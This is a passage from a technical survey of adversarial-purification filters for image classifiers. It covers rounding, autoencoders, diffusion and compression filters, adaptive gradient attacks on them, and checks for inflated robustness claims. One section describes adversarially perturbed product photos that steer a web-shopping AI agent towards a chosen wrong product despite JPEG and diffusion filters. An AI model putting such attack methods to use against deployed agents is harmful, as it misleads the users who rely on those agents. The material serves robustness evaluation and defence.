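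The filter has a clearer advantage when the classifier is weak. Adversarial training gave Vaishnavi and colleagues' fully connected classifier 71.76% accuracy under PGD, while the filter gave it 85.33% without changing its weights. The likely reason is that a convolutional filter adds capacity that a weak classifier lacks. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust classification needed a much larger network than ordinary classification, and very small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label.

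Recent figures for adversarial training on MNIST are similar. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026), standard PGD training of Mądry and colleagues' network design gives 98.71% accuracy on clean digits and 93.86% under a 50-step PGD attack. The original network scored 93.2% against a 40-step attack. The paper's method attacks only 30% of each training batch and reaches 93.74%, so most of the recent progress has been in reducing computation.

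All of these accuracies are upper bounds on robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which includes MNIST among its datasets, also measures certified accuracy, the share of images for which a program can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and neither filter paper gives a lower bound.

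### Black and white pixels

Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. Suppose a filter sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and the rest to 1. To flip a pixel that starts at 0 or 1, the attacker must then change it by at least 0.5. At ε = 0.3, the attacker can flip only pixels that started between 0.2 and 0.8, which are mostly at the edges of strokes.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much rounding pixel values helps against an adaptive attacker. They used BPDA with 100 steps at ε = 0.3, replacing the rounding with a smooth curve in the backward pass. Rounding raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0% to 75.39%, and retraining the classifier on rounded images raised it to 80.91%. For an adversarially trained classifier, rounding raised accuracy from 92.72% to 97.32%. Accuracy on clean digits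 fell by less than half a percentage point in each case.

A one-line filter with no weights did far better than Kim and colleagues' trained autoencoder, which kept 2.45% accuracy under adaptive PGD at almost the same perturbation budget.

Chen and colleagues also explain the result mathematically. In an idealised model where pixel values cluster tightly around a few well-separated levels, rounding to those levels lets the system withstand perturbations about five times as large as the classifier could alone. MNIST comes close to this model.

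Adversarial training can also lead a network to threshold its input. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST classifier used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters compute max(0, αx − β) for each pixel x, so they output zero for any pixel below a threshold, which removes small changes to dark pixels. The later layers receive three copies of the image, each with a different threshold.

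When the group built these features into a network by hand and trained it normally, the network misclassified every test image under PGD. Rounding may have worked better because it erases changes to both dark and bright pixels, while the threshold filter erases only changes to dark ones. Neither group tested this explanation.

### Robustness to one kind of change

Thresholds and rounding protect against small changes to many pixels, but not against large changes to a few. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested several classifiers under three limits on the attacker: a change of 0.3 per pixel, a total change of Euclidean length 1.5, and 12 changed pixels. For each image, they kept the most successful of many attacks.

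| Classifier | Clean | Per pixel, 0.3 | Euclidean, 1.5 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Network trained on rounded images | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| One autoencoder per digit | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| One autoencoder per digit, rounded images | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network is the most robust under the limit it was trained for and the least robust when the attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. Changing at most 4 pixels was enough to fool it on half of the digits, compared with 9 for the ordinary network.

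Rounding fails under the Euclidean limit because it can enlarge the perturbation. An attacker with a budget of 1.5 can move nine black pixels to 0.5, since √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5. Rounding then turns all nine fully white, which doubles the length of the perturbation to 3.

The last two rows come from Schott and colleagues' design, which uses variational autoencoders as the classifier instead of as a filter. They train one on each digit, fit all ten to the input image, and pick the digit whose autoencoder fits the image best, so there is no separate classifier for a reconstruction to fool. The method is slow, and a first attempt on CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of clean images correctly, so it has remained mainly a demonstration that MNIST robustness need not depend on thresholds.

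Schott and colleagues also show how thresholds can cause attacks to miss adversarial examples. At a Euclidean limit of 1.5, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 88% accuracy against an iterative gradient attack but only 37% against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels. At a limit of 3, Vaishnavi and colleagues report 74.44% accuracy against the CW attack for their filter and 52.10% for an adversarially trained classifier. Schott and colleagues reduced such a classifier to 35% at half that distance, so the CW attack on the filters was probably too weak. Vaishnavi and colleagues left query attacks such as the Boundary Attack to future work.

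### A 2026 test of rounding

The 16-level rounding tested in *Evasion Attacks* raised a small MNIST classifier's accuracy on stored PGD images from 32.47% to 46.56% at ε = 0.15. The gain was between 14.08 and 14.60 points over five random starts, so it isn't noise.

Most of the gain from rounding may come from the spacing of the levels, which are multiples of 1/15. A black pixel that the attacker has raised by 0.15 rounds to 2/15, or 0.133, and a white pixel lowered by 0.15 also ends up 0.133 from its original value. Rounding therefore shrinks these perturbations by about a ninth. In the study, accuracy under PGD was 75.14% at ε = 0.10 and 32.47% at ε = 0.15. A straight line between those points gives about 46.7% at 0.133, almost exactly the accuracy with rounding.

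By the same reasoning, rounding should hurt at a slightly larger budget, because a change of 0.17 rounds up to 0.20, where the classifier's accuracy was 6.02%.

The design tests the rounding only against one stored set of perturbations, not against an attacker who recomputes the perturbation with the rounding in place. Such an attacker could, for example, push grey pixels just past the nearest rounding threshold. The authors call the defence illustrative and don't claim that it is robust. Rounding to two levels would have suited MNIST better, because a change of 0.15 can't move a black or white pixel across 0.5.

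### From digits to colour photographs

Colour photographs have pixel values spread over the whole range, so there is no empty gap in which to place a rounding threshold. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment on CIFAR-10. With an ordinary classifier and perturbations limited to only 2/255, rounding each colour channel to 16 levels raised accuracy under attack from 4.20% to 6.72%. Rounding to two levels raised it to 18.05%, but cut accuracy on clean images from 95.01% to 38.30%. With an adversarially trained classifier and a limit of 8/255, the best gain was less than two percentage points. Even on Fashion-MNIST, which is greyscale like MNIST, rounding to two levels lowered an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under attack from 71.53% to 66.52%.

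Adversarially trained filters still add some robustness on photographs, but against much smaller perturbations and with a larger loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about a tenth of the MNIST budget, Li and colleagues' filter kept 43.6% accuracy under adaptive PGD, compared with 48.2% for an adversarially trained classifier, and lowered clean accuracy from 89.2% to 63.5%. Vaishnavi and colleagues' filter nearly matched adversarial training on their strongest classifier (45.34% against 45.89%), but it didn't protect classifiers it hadn't been trained with.

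These CIFAR-10 figures would probably be lower under stronger attacks, since Li and colleagues used only ten PGD steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack for one fast form of adversarial training at 8/255.

Part of the difference between the datasets exists even without a defence. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares three network designs, each trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks were more robust at every stage of training examined, except that one design tied after its first epoch.

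A gain on MNIST is therefore weak evidence for a gain on colour images, especially if the filter works by pushing pixels towards black or white. A loss on MNIST is also weak evidence for a loss on colour images, since the Purdue group's 2021 DAE did harm on MNIST under adaptive PGD but helped on CIFAR-10. A filter meant to protect a photograph classifier has to be tested with the adaptive attack on photographs.

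## Diffusion and compression filters since 2022

Since 2022, researchers have built much larger filters to protect photograph classifiers, some from diffusion models (the networks behind many image generators) and some from neural networks that compress images. An adaptive attack on such a filter takes far more computation than one on a small autoencoder, and it is easy to get wrong. For example, the first published accuracy for DiffPure, an early diffusion filter that later studies use as a benchmark, was nearly 30 points higher than its accuracy under current attacks that use exact gradients.

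### Adding noise and then removing it

A diffusion model is trained on clean images mixed with a known amount of random Gaussian noise, and it learns to predict that noise with the least squared error. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image, so the network is in effect a denoising autoencoder that works at many noise levels and is never trained on attacked images. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually adding some fresh noise at each step.

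Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a ready-made model of this kind as a filter and called it DiffPure. It first mixes the attacked image x′ with noise:

x_t = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n

Here n is random Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. The model then denoises x_t step by step, and the classifier labels the result. Under a common noise schedule, the first 100 of the 1,000 noise steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, at least five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. The noise overwhelms the perturbation, and the model generates plausible detail to replace what the noise destroyed.

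The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the object in the image. Nie and colleagues prove that the statistical difference between clean and attacked images can only shrink as the noise grows, but they do not prove that the remaining difference is too small to change a label. For CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, they used a tenth of the full noise schedule.

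DiffPure's main advantage is that it isn't fitted to any attack. In the DiffPure paper's tests on CIFAR-10, a classifier trained against per-pixel perturbations kept 49.0% accuracy under such perturbations but only 4.8% under an attack that slightly warps the image. With DiffPure, accuracy was 70.0% and 55.0%, respectively.

### Why the adaptive gradient is hard to compute

The chain rule works for DiffPure as it does for an autoencoder, but the chain is much longer because DiffPure runs its network at every denoising step. Backpropagation normally stores the internal results of each run, so the memory it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps. With dozens or hundreds of steps, it soon needs more memory than a graphics card has.

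Many earlier evaluations used the identity version of BPDA. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising process. This method needs constant memory and is exact in theory, but in practice a numerical solver takes finite steps, and the resulting errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

The filter also draws new random numbers at every step, so the attacker needs EOT as well. *DiffAttack* (2023) describes a third difficulty: gradients can vanish or explode when backpropagated through so many steps.

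Much of the robustness measured in the 2022 paper seems to have come from randomness. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, using the same network, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier, but it could equally mean that randomness was obstructing their attack.

### One filter measured over four years

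Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, approximated the gradient by computing it through a shortened version of the filter that fits in memory, which they call a surrogate process. This version removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They then tested the resulting attack images on the full filter.

The table tracks results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, with the same classifier design and samples of about 500 test images. The last row comes from *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026).

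| Study | Attack | Gradient through the filter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA with EOT | Identity | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Shortened process | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Shortened process | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD with EOT | Exact | 41.76% |

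Changing both the gradient and the attack lowered accuracy far more than changing either alone. Under AutoAttack, replacing the adjoint gradient with a better one lowered accuracy only from 70.64% to 63.60%. With the adjoint gradient, PGD did no better than AutoAttack. PGD with the better gradient lowered accuracy to 46.84%. AutoAttack is the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers, which make no random choices. For diffusion filters, Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT instead.

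Other groups reached similar results. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* quotes 45.83% from the re-evaluation in *ADBM* (2024). With about 500 images, sampling error alone is about four points either way, so the figures from 2023 onwards are hard to tell apart, but the fall from 70.64% is far too large to be explained by it.

In 2022 DiffPure appeared to beat the best comparable adversarially trained classifier by about five points (70.64% to 65.24%). At the later figure of 42%, it is more than 20 points behind that classifier.

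DiffPure holds up against small Euclidean perturbations. With the perturbation's length limited to 0.5, Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, and an attack using the exact gradients of Du and colleagues still left 77.65%. That limit is strict, since changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length about 1.74.

The filter does much worse against an attack that has no per-pixel cap. The DiffBreak attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes and instead limits how different the image looks according to a learned similarity measure. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack left a DiffPure-style filter with 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This result isn't comparable with those in the table, but it weakens the claim that the filter works against any attack.

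### How MEFA obtains exact gradients

Du and colleagues compute the true gradient through every denoising step using gradient checkpointing, which recomputes the network's internal results when they are needed. The attack first runs the whole filter forwards, saving only the image and the random noise at each step. It then works backwards from the last step. It reruns each step from its saved image and noise, multiplies the incoming gradient by that step's Jacobian, and discards the internal results before moving on.

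The saved images are small and stored in ordinary memory, so graphics memory use stays constant however many steps the filter has. Checkpointing takes about twice the computing time. Standard backpropagation through one of their filters, which has 1,500 steps, ran out of memory after 150. The checkpointed gradients agreed with the exact ones to within about one part in a million.

Their experiments compared BPDA with exact gradients on the same filters and the same 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Both attacks averaged 20 random draws per step.

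| Filter | No attack | BPDA | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Diffusion model with discrete steps | 91% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based model | 85% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

An energy-based model scores how plausible an image is, and the filter changes the image in many small, noisy steps to improve that score. Du and colleagues obtained the filter's drop to 6.08% after retraining the model with a smoother activation function to make it easier to attack, and they left filters with non-smooth activations to future work. The published filter may therefore be harder to break by this route.

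On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure kept 22% accuracy with one classifier and 34% with another, compared with the 40.93% and 44.39% its designers reported. These figures come from only 100 images.

MEFA also scores random filters differently. A single run may classify an image correctly by luck, so Du and colleagues pass each attacked image through the filter 50 times and average the classifier's scores. Averaging can raise accuracy as well as lower it. When they re-scored images from *DiffAttack*, DiffPure's accuracy rose from the originally reported 46.88% to 61.57%. Counting an image as broken as soon as one random run fails makes the attack look stronger than it is.

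### What the filter does to the image

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* found that diffusion filters move attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals, contrary to the usual explanation that they move them closer. The average Euclidean distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before filtering to 3.64 afterwards. The same thing happened with other attacks, with purely random noise and on ImageNet. APE-GAN also moved attacked digits away from their originals, but there the attacker had designed the images to exploit the filter.

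Most of that movement comes from the filter's own random choices. If the researchers fixed the random numbers, slightly different versions of an image landed close together, and the spread around their centre shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. The filter thus moves the image somewhere else but squeezes the attacker's changes as it does so. The paper measures the squeeze by the compression rate

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

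where f is the filter with its random numbers fixed and η is a small random change. A rate of 1 means that the filter preserves the size of the change.

The compression rate predicted robustness well. As the researchers increased the noise from 10 steps to 150, the rate fell from 0.55 to 0.20, and accuracy against an attacker who knew the random numbers rose from 0.1% to 35.3%. At the usual 100 steps, accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 71.9% when the filter drew new random numbers after an ordinary PGD attack. On ImageNet, fixing the random numbers cut accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

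The 23.7% estimates how much protection would remain if the attacker knew the random numbers in advance. A real attacker can't know them, so the figure doesn't predict what one would achieve. It is well above zero, so the filter gives some real protection, though much less than the early figures implied.

### Compression filters and realistic reconstructions

Neural compression resembles the autoencoder filter even more closely, because it also passes the image through an encoder and a decoder. Designers can train the decoder only to stay close to the original pixels, or also to produce natural-looking images. A decoder trained for both may replace a tree's exact leaf texture with invented but believable leaves. *Keep It Real* calls this natural look realism and tests whether it makes a filter harder to attack.

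Some of the models come in two versions or have a realism setting, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The researchers placed each before an ImageNet classifier and attacked it with several adaptive methods, using ten steps of PGD at 4/255. The table gives accuracy under the most effective attack.

| Compression model | Clean, low realism | Clean, high realism | Attacked, low realism | Attacked, high realism |
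|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 78.73% | 61.53% | 0.98% | 11.83% |
| MRIC | 52.80% | 63.06% | 26.68% | 39.00% |
| CRDR | 46.02% | 61.72% | 16.30% | 34.50% |

The realistic version did better under attack in every case. Better accuracy on clean images explains only part of the gain for MRIC and CRDR. Under attack, CRDR kept 56% of its clean accuracy with high realism and 35% with low realism.

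Realistic decoders might resist attacks only because they mask their gradients, and several tests checked for this. One raised the budget to 16/255 and the attack to 400 steps, at which point an attack with useful gradients should almost always succeed. It reduced the accuracy of CRDR with high realism to 1.30%. Hyperprior kept 77.84%, which suggested that its gradients were useless. Replacing them with random numbers made almost no difference, which confirmed this.

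They also trained a separate network to imitate each filter and used its gradients for BPDA. At 4/255, this attack reduced accuracy with Hyperprior from 78.84% to 0.98%. Against CRDR with high realism, it left accuracy at 47.62%, compared with 35.88% when using the true gradient, so the true gradient was informative. They also mapped how the loss varies around attacked images. The loss surface was about six times as uneven with CRDR as with the classifier alone, but no more uneven at high realism than at low.

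This is good evidence that masking doesn't explain the difference between realistic and unrealistic filters. It is weaker evidence for the absolute accuracies, because the uneven loss surface suggests some masking at both settings. Running the attack for longer also lowered accuracy. At 4/255, CRDR's accuracy after 400 steps of PGD was 19.22% with high realism and 7.68% with low, compared with 36.10% and 16.24% after ten steps. High realism still helped, but accuracy fell by about half at both settings. It had almost stopped falling by 200 steps, so longer runs of the same attack would probably lower it only slightly.

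The benefit also depends on the classifier. When the researchers put CRDR in front of 11 classifiers that were already robust, accuracy fell for all of them.

CRDR is also fast enough to test thoroughly. It processed 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's diffusion filter took over an hour.

### Perturbations that carry over from one filter to another

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested whether an attacker needs the defender's actual filter. They built a small diffusion filter with three denoising steps and attacked it together with an ImageNet classifier, using 40 steps of PGD at 4/255 and averaging five random draws. They fed the resulting images to eight other filters in front of the same classifier, without further queries or adjustments.

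| Target filter | Success of blind PGD | Success of images made on the small diffusion filter |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff, the most resistant | 5.0% | 58.0% |

Across all eight filters, the average success rate was about 79%, compared with 16% for the blind attack. The paper's headline averages, 80.4% and 25.7%, also include the classifier with no filter. In the blind test alone, DiffPure appeared to stop 94% of attacks.

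How well an attack transfers depends on the surrogate filter used to make it. Adversarial images made against a simple blurring filter got past other blurring filters almost every time but got past DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak filter leaves many pixels open to attack, so the perturbation relies on changes that a stronger filter removes.

Their attacker knew the exact classifier, and only the filter was secret, as is common when a defender adds a private filter to a public model. Carlini and Wagner needed 32 surrogate autoencoders to get past MagNet in 2017, but that attack also had to evade detectors and produce a chosen label.

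### A JPEG filter in front of an AI agent

The gap between results on blind and adaptive tests is just as wide for the newest uses of filters. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, an AI agent picks the requested product out of five from a picture of a web page. The attacker controls the photo of one wrong product and may change each pixel by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable.

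The blind attacker here was stronger than in most studies because the researchers had optimised some of the perturbations to survive random compression, resizing, noise and blur, as a photo uploaded to a shop would have to. With a JPEG filter at quality 60, the agent still chose correctly on 40.0% of 60 attacked pages. The adaptive attacker started from those images and took 60 more steps through the filter, using BPDA for the rounding inside JPEG. Accuracy fell to 8.3%, below the 20% expected from random guessing, because the attacker was steering the agent to a particular product. The uncertainty ranges (28% to 52% and 2% to 17%) don't overlap, even with so few pages.

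A diffusion filter did better on the same pages, falling from 87.5% to 57.5%, and a version with more noise fell only from 89.2% to 80.8%. The researchers call the adaptive figures for diffusion filters upper bounds. Their attack averaged only two random draws per step, compared with 20 in DiffPure's CIFAR-10 tests, so a more thorough attack might lower the figures considerably.

### What carries over to a small MNIST autoencoder

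A small autoencoder has none of the features that made these filters hard to evaluate. The 2018 Purdue filter runs once per image and makes no random choices. Ordinary backpropagation gives its exact gradient. Attacking all 10,000 MNIST test digits with 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starts takes 20 million gradient calculations. With about 575,000 weights in the filter and classifier, that is very roughly 50 trillion arithmetic operations, which one graphics card could do in a few minutes at most. Du and colleagues report that a single 100-step attack on some of their filters takes several days.

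Researchers who tested diffusion filters with approximate gradients in 2022 at least had a practical reason to do so. That reason doesn't apply to the small MNIST filters of 2025, such as the one Bhatia and colleagues tested only with perturbations made against the classifier without the filter.

The compression rate is also easy to measure on an autoencoder, but it could be misleading on its own because it averages over random perturbations, and the Purdue filter probably magnified adversarial ones. The rate would have to be computed for adversarial perturbations too.

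Whether realism helps on MNIST is an open question. APE-GAN's training rewarded realistic digits and Defense-GAN could output only such digits, but adaptive attacks broke both. Neither experiment compared the same filter with and without the reward for realism, as the ImageNet study did. On MNIST, that comparison would need only two small autoencoders and one adaptive attack.

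## How to tell whether a reported gain is real

Most readers of a paper on an autoencoder filter have only its tables. The tables are often enough to show that an attack wasn't working, because accuracy under a competent attack has to follow a few rules. Carlini and colleagues put many of these rules into a checklist in 2019, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues added lessons from circumventing thirteen defences. Other checks need the trained networks.

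The tables in Waghela, Sen and Rakshit's *Robust Image Classification* (2024) are useful for practice because they cover a wide range of budgets. Their classifier is a version of VGG16, a convolutional network much larger than the Purdue group's. They computed FGSM and PGD images of MNIST digits on that classifier and trained a convolutional autoencoder to restore the originals, once on FGSM images and once on PGD images. They then compared accuracy with and without the autoencoder. The table shows most of their MNIST results, with dashes where they ran no test.

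| ε | FGSM, bare classifier | FGSM, with filter | PGD, bare classifier | PGD, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.09% | 95.69% | 99.27% | 92.03% |
| 0.05 | – | – | 61.35% | 93.42% |
| 0.1 | 90.77% | 93.72% | 17.25% | 93.18% |
| 0.2 | 82.48% | 93.09% | 1.81% | 91.23% |
| 0.3 | 72.78% | 91.98% | 1.22% | 90.28% |
| 0.4 | 57.53% | 89.45% | 1.26% | 90.23% |
| 0.5 | 41.39% | 86.95% | – | – |
| 0.6 | 26.21% | 86.09% | – | – |
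| 0.7 | 16.11% | 86.29% | – | – |
| 0.8 | 9.94% | 87.92% | – | – |
| 0.9 | 7.14% | 75.27% | – | – |
| 1.0 | 5.28% | 35.71% | – | – |

### The ceiling at ε = 0.5

An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.5 can turn all 10,000 test images into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than always guessing the most common digit. In the MNIST test set that digit is 1, with 1,135 images, so robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 or above cannot exceed 11.35% for any filter or classifier. A reader can check a reported accuracy against this limit without running an attack.

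Waghela and colleagues report 86.95% accuracy under FGSM with the filter at ε = 0.5 and 87.92% at 0.8. More than 75 points of each figure come from FGSM failing to find perturbations that certainly exist. The bare classifier's 41.39% at ε = 0.5 is also too high, so FGSM was failing even without the filter.

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders* (Mandal, 2023) reports 92.09% accuracy behind a similar filter at ε = 0.6, against 26.48% without it. The paper ranks this above Defense-GAN (85.29%) and PuVAE, a filter based on a variational autoencoder (81.33%). All three are about 70 points or more above the ceiling, so the ranking compares the filters only against one weak attack. Mandal chose 0.6 because a larger ε makes the original image impossible to recover, but an attacker can already do that at 0.5 by turning every pixel the same grey.

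The two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. Both use a VGG16 classifier and a convolutional autoencoder with random noise added to its latent code, and their MNIST accuracies without a filter agree to within one percentage point at every attack budget they both test.

The ε at which the ceiling starts to apply depends on the pixel scale. If the images ran from −1 to 1, a budget of 0.5 would be only a quarter of the range, and the ceiling would apply from ε = 1. Waghela and colleagues describe their range as "typically" 0 to 1, but their 35.71% at ε = 1 would be impossible as a robust accuracy on either scale.

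The ceiling no longer applies to most digits when ε is just below 0.5. At ε = 0.49, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.49 and lower a white one only to 0.51, so a filter that rounds at 0.5 could still distinguish them. This check therefore can't rule out the figures at ε = 0.3 and 0.4, or the Purdue filter's 95.96% at ε = 0.25.

### Accuracy that rises with the budget

Any perturbation allowed at ε = 0.6 is also allowed at ε = 0.8, so robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. If measured accuracy rises, the attack at the larger budget has missed perturbations that worked at the smaller one.

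With the filter in place, accuracy under FGSM rises from 86.09% at ε = 0.6 to 87.92% at ε = 0.8. Under PGD, it rises from 92.03% with no attack to 93.42% at ε = 0.05. The sampling error on 10,000 images is about 0.3 points at these accuracies, so these rises are unlikely to be due to chance. On Fashion-MNIST, the rise under FGSM is larger, from 65.58% at ε = 0.5 to 71.75% at ε = 0.9.

A reader can partly correct such a table by replacing each accuracy with the lowest one reported at that ε or any smaller ε. The attacker at ε = 0.8 could have used the perturbations from 0.6, so 86.09% is an upper bound there too. The attacker at ε = 0.05 could have left the images unchanged, which gives 92.03%.

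FGSM's fixed step size probably explains the rise in accuracy at large budgets. At ε = 0.8, a black pixel ends at 0 or 0.8 and a white one at 1 or 0.2. Because these four values differ, a filter trained on such images can learn that 0.2 used to be white and 0.8 used to be black. At ε = 0.5, raised black pixels and lowered white ones both end at 0.5, so the filter can't distinguish them. The gap between them is 0.2 at ε = 0.6 and 0.6 at ε = 0.8, which fits the recovery in accuracy.

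At ε = 1 this information is gone, because each pixel becomes black or white depending only on the sign of its gradient. Accuracy drops to 35.71%, still three times the ceiling, which suggests that the filter gets some information about the digit from the pattern of signs.

The small rise under PGD needs another explanation. Waghela and colleagues describe training on attacked images and don't mention clean ones, which the Purdue group had included, so this filter may not have been trained on clean digits. Label leaking is a less likely cause because PGD is iterative.

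The rows for ε = 0 are also worth checking, since two tables for the same classifier should agree when there is no attack. They nearly agree on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST the bare classifier scores 90.77% in the FGSM table and 96.03% in the PGD table, so either the classifiers differ or one figure is a misprint. The FGSM-trained filter lowers clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 74.79%, a loss of at least about 16 points, which the paper's conclusion omits.

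### One step against many

PGD should leave lower accuracy than FGSM at the same budget. On the bare MNIST classifier at ε = 0.3, accuracy is 72.78% under FGSM and 1.22% under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have made this classifier seem fairly robust.

With the filter in place, accuracy is 91.98% under one attack and 90.28% under the other, so the gap shrinks from about 72 points to less than two. A stronger attack should still have a large advantage over a weak one if both take the filter into account, as PGD did over FGSM in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The gap here is probably small because both attacks targeted the classifier without the filter. Each filter was also tested only against the kind of attack it was trained on, which Carlini and colleagues warn is likely to overestimate robustness.

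On Fashion-MNIST, PGD lowers accuracy less than FGSM at ε = 0.4 even without a filter, although PGD should be the stronger attack. The unfiltered classifier's accuracy is 24.35% under FGSM and 29.48% under PGD. Its accuracy under PGD also stays between 29.4% and 29.6% at every ε from 0.1 to 0.4. The PGD steps may be too small or too few to use the larger budget, but Waghela and colleagues report neither their number nor their size, so readers can't check. The 2019 checklist asks authors to report both.

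Results can pass all of these checks even if the attack was computed without the filter, as Bhatia and colleagues' was. Their accuracies fall steadily as ε grows, and their budgets stay below the point where the ceiling applies. Finding out what an adaptive attacker could do requires running an attack that takes the filter into account.

### Attacking the filtered system properly

The next step is to join the filter and classifier and attack them as one model. Waghela and colleagues' filter would make this easy, because its activation functions, including the final sigmoid, are all smooth. If the random noise in its code stays on during testing, the attacker should also average gradients over several draws of the noise. In their conclusion, Waghela and colleagues leave the CW attack and adaptive attacks to future work.

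A reported gain may not be real even if the paper includes an attack described as adaptive. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They circumvented thirteen defences, nearly all of which had already had such an evaluation.

One of these, Mixup Inference, blends the input image with several others and averages the classifier's outputs. On a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 42.5% accuracy without the defence, its designers reported 63.4% against a blind attacker and about 57% against an adaptive one. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious of this small difference, since knowing about a defence should usually help an attacker a lot. The designers' adaptive attack built several perturbations separately and then averaged them. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient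 through the blending at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, 1.4 points above the undefended classifier.

The choice of loss matters too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how cross-entropy can make a classifier look robust. If z_i is the classifier's score for class i before it becomes a probability p_i, the gradient of cross-entropy is

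∇ₓJ = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i · ∇ₓz_i

When the classifier is almost certain of the correct label y, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0. The whole gradient can then round to zero in the computer's arithmetic. Multiplying all the scores by 100 can cause this without changing any predicted label.

Their alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

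DLR = − (z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Suppose the classifier's three highest scores are 10, 6 and 2, and the 10 belongs to the correct digit. The DLR loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it. The loss becomes positive only when the classifier picks the wrong digit.

Croce and Hein ran an improved PGD attack with different losses on 43 classifiers trained to be robust. Average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the CW loss and 48.53% with DLR, so changing only the loss lowered it by as much as 5.47 points. A filter that ends in a sigmoid gives another reason to try several losses, because the sigmoid can also shrink gradients.

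An attack also needs enough steps and starting points. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. They also mention that earlier work found at least 10 random starting points effective.

### When the attack through the filter is the weaker one

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a filter that looks robust to attacks through it and has no robustness at all. They put a standard image denoiser in front of a frozen classifier and trained the denoiser on adversarial images for at most one epoch, with a very small learning rate. The denoiser has no rounding and no random step, and it includes a shortcut connection of the kind that usually helps gradients flow. These are their results for one CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255:

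| Attack | Classifier alone | With the denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 starts | 0% | 88% |
| Square, which uses only queries | 1% | 1% |
| PGD with the bare classifier's gradient | – | 0% |

The last attack ignores the filter when it computes the gradient, so it is close to a blind attack. It was used because the denoiser hardly changes the image. It succeeded on every image, while PGD with gradients taken through the filter failed on most. A fair evaluation should therefore include a blind attack as well as adaptive ones.

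Carlini and colleagues recommend a gradient-free attack to catch misleading gradients like these, and here accuracy was 87 points lower under Square, which is gradient-free, than under PGD through the filter. But this check can fail too. When Boytsov and colleagues chose at random among three such filtered classifiers for each query, accuracy was 74% under Square and 3% under the attack that used the gradients of the classifiers without their filters.

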